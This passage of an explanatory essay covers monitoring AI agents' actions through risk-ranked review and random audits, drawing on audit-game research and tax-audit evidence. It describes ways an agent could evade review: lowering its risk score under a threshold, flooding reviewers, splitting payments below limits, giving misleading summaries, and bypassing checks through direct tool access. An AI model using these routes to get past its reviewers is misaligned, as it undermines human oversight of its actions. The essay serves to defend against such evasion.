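| Payments | 10 | −5 | 1 |
| Customer records | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Test server | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

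If the reviewer always checks payments, the most valuable target, the attacker can gain 5 from the customer records. If the reviewer checks payments on 60% of days and customer records on 40%, in an unpredictable order, the attacker's best option gains only 1 on average. The test server needs no checks because an attack there would gain even less. The policy works even if the attacker knows these percentages.

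Blocki and colleagues show that the best policy generally checks some targets just enough to make them no more attractive than the attacker's best option, and leaves the rest unchecked because they are less attractive even without checks. But setting these checks requires knowing what each target is worth to the attacker. An organisation that does not know what its agents might gain has good reason to give every action some chance of review.

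Random checking also has to cover every route to the same goal. In an example by Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, a loan applicant can earn a credential honestly at a cost of 0.6, fake an income figure for 0.3 or fake an asset figure for 0.2. Being caught adds a penalty of 2. If the lender checks 20% of asset figures, the expected cost of faking one rises to 0.6, the same as the honest route, but the applicant will fake the income figure instead unless the lender also checks at least 15% of those. They prove that finding the best allocation of a fixed number of checks is computationally intractable in general when people have different, overlapping routes. AI agents with many tools could easily create this situation.

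The problem is also harder when agents compete for a fixed number of places. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) finds a simple optimal audit policy when everyone above a threshold receives a benefit, but not when only the top few do. A ranked review queue resembles the second case, because each action's chance of review depends on the scores of all the others.

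Randomness can also make the threshold gradual. With a sharp threshold of 40, lowering a score from 41 to 39 cuts the chance of review from 100% to zero. If the chance instead rises steadily from zero at a score of 20 to 100% at 60, the same change cuts it only from 52.5% to 47.5%, so an agent gains little by lowering its score two points. Braverman and Garg prove that such random decisions can improve results when people adapt to the rule, but they also find that the arrangement is unstable. Once nobody is manipulating the score, the decision-maker can improve accuracy by returning to a sharp threshold, which makes manipulation worthwhile again.

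### What a random share adds

Suppose the three reviewers spend 81 of their 90 hourly reviews on the highest-scoring actions and draw the other nine at random from the remaining 919. Each of those 919 actions then has about a 1% chance of review. This is far below the 12.5% needed in the deterrence example, but the organisation can weight the draw. If 40 of the 919 actions move money or change a live database, using five of the nine random reviews on them would give each a 12.5% chance, and the other four reviews would give each remaining action about a 0.5% chance. Each check must also go to a suitable reviewer. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) allows for auditors who lack the expertise or authority to check certain targets.

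Random checks also measure the score's errors, which ranked reviews cannot do because people learn only about the actions they check. Suppose reviewers check an unweighted random sample of 900 low-scoring actions over 100 hours and find two dangerous ones. The best estimate is then about 200 dangerous actions among all 91,900 low-scoring ones, but with so few cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 740. If reviewers recognise only 80% of dangerous actions, the best estimate rises to about 250. In a weighted sample, each dangerous action found counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so one with a 12.5% chance represents eight and one with a 0.5% chance represents 200.

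Random checks can also help explain why targeted checks find more or fewer problems over time. Between 1999 and 2009, the share of targeted British tax audits that found unpaid tax rose from 55% to about 75%. Random audits over the same period showed no such rise in underpayment, so Advani, in *Who does and doesn't pay taxes?*, concludes that the tax authority had become better at choosing whom to audit. Similarly, an organisation whose reviewers find fewer dangerous actions could use random checks to learn whether its agents have become safer or its risk score has become worse.

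### What random checks cost

The best evidence on what is lost by choosing a share of reviews at random comes from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), Henderson, Chugg and colleagues worked with the IRS to test methods of selecting tax returns for audit, using audits from 2006 to 2014. Each method could choose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. They knew the result of every audit, so they could compare how much money each method would have recovered and how well it would have estimated underpayment among all taxpayers.

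| Method | Unpaid tax found | Average error in estimated underpayment | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 36.5% |
| The same, with a 10% random share | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 38.3% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 53.1% |

Making 10% of the audits random reduced the money found by about 5%, a difference that could be due to chance, and cut the average error by more than half. The loss was small, probably because random audits replace the least promising targeted ones. Similarly, the nine random reviews an hour would take 18 minutes of reviewers' time but replace only the reviews of actions ranked 82nd to 90th.

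These estimates combined the random audits with a model's predictions. Estimates from the random audits alone had a smaller average error, 4.3%, but varied so much between simulations that any single one could be badly wrong. Henderson and colleagues also propose a method that gives riskier returns a higher chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. It found $41.5 million with an average error of 0.4%, but its estimates varied almost as much as those from random audits alone.

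Results will probably be worse with AI agents, for two reasons. Nearly half of the random tax audits found a meaningful underpayment, but perhaps only one agent action in 100 or 1,000 is dangerous, so the same number of checks would find far fewer problems. The experiment also used past tax returns, so it could not show whether taxpayers would have changed their behavior in response to the policy.

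The IRS has long used random audits to train the risk score that helps it choose other returns to audit. It now uses AI models to select its research sample, which *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US government watchdog GAO, criticised for poor documentation. Each year the IRS randomly selects 1,500 returns from groups the models create, and in most years it adds 2,500 with a high predicted underpayment. According to GAO, IRS officials acknowledged that smaller samples would make their estimates less certain. GAO warned that it could take years to find out whether the models rank risk correctly. An organisation that updates its agents every few months may not have that long, and would need a larger random sample after each update.

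In Britain, 36% of randomly audited taxpayers had underpaid. Advani (2019) calculates that a random audit cost around £2,500 and recovered an average of £830 at once and another £1,230 over the next five years, while targeted audits returned four to six times their cost. Random audits are therefore a worse investment in terms of money recovered, so the case for them depends on the information they provide.

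*The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2023) studied more than 53,000 randomly audited returns and found that only people whose returns contained errors paid more afterwards. The increase lasted longer for stable types of income. Advani attributes the increase to the tax authority's new information about those people's incomes, which gradually goes out of date, rather than to a greater fear of being caught. Random checks may therefore change behavior mainly where they find something, which would make them more useful against drift than as a general deterrent.

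### Overload as a weakness

An agent can also get past reviewers by giving them too much to do, intentionally or not. In Turan's simulation, a reviewer who was sent 26% of routine actions instead of 88% stayed fresh enough to catch a dangerous action after up to about 100 harmless ones. By about 250, the lower rate no longer helped. Real reviewers would probably do worse, because they make mistakes even when fresh.

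A surge in agents' actions can overwhelm random checks too. Nine random reviews an hour give each of 919 low-scoring actions a 1% chance of being reviewed. If agents start taking ten times as many, that chance falls to 0.1%. Keeping it at 1% would take about 90 reviews an hour, the team's entire capacity. The organisation therefore needs to limit how many actions each agent can take, and should treat a sudden rise in requests as a reason to slow or pause the agents responsible.

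### Other defences

A score is harder to manipulate if it uses information the agent cannot edit. The bank's record of where a payment is going is better evidence than the agent's description of it. An agent also has less reason to change a feature that the violation depends on. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam, where a message that links to malware loses its purpose if the sender removes the link. Even with imperfect estimates of what senders would lose by changing their messages, the method did better than a standard classifier once there was some manipulation.

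*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) recommends basing scores on features that cause the outcome. A person who changes such a feature can change the real result as well as the score. By this reasoning, a score should give credit for a tested backup, which limits the damage from a deletion, but not for a reassuring tone, which only tends to accompany safe actions. Developers still have to know which features are causes, and they may not know this for a new kind of agent.

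Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the agent. If they see only the agent's summary, a misleading summary can make both ranked review and random checks fail. They should also see the user's original request and the system's record of what would change. Reading both takes time, so it makes sense to require it mainly for consequential actions and random checks.

Some evasion is visible only across several actions or agents, as when an agent splits a large payment to stay below an approval limit. A limit on the total paid to one recipient in a day would catch this, even if different agents made the payments. Such totals work only if every payment passes through the system that adds them up. Turan argues that the only true protection against bypassing a check is to give the agent no direct access to files, networks or other tools, so that every action must go through the check.

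Finally, the organisation should reserve time for random checks. They are the easiest reviews to drop on a busy day because each one usually finds nothing, but an attacker may act or a new fault may spread during a surge in work. If reviewers can suspend the checks whenever the queue grows, anyone who can lengthen the queue can stop the checks.
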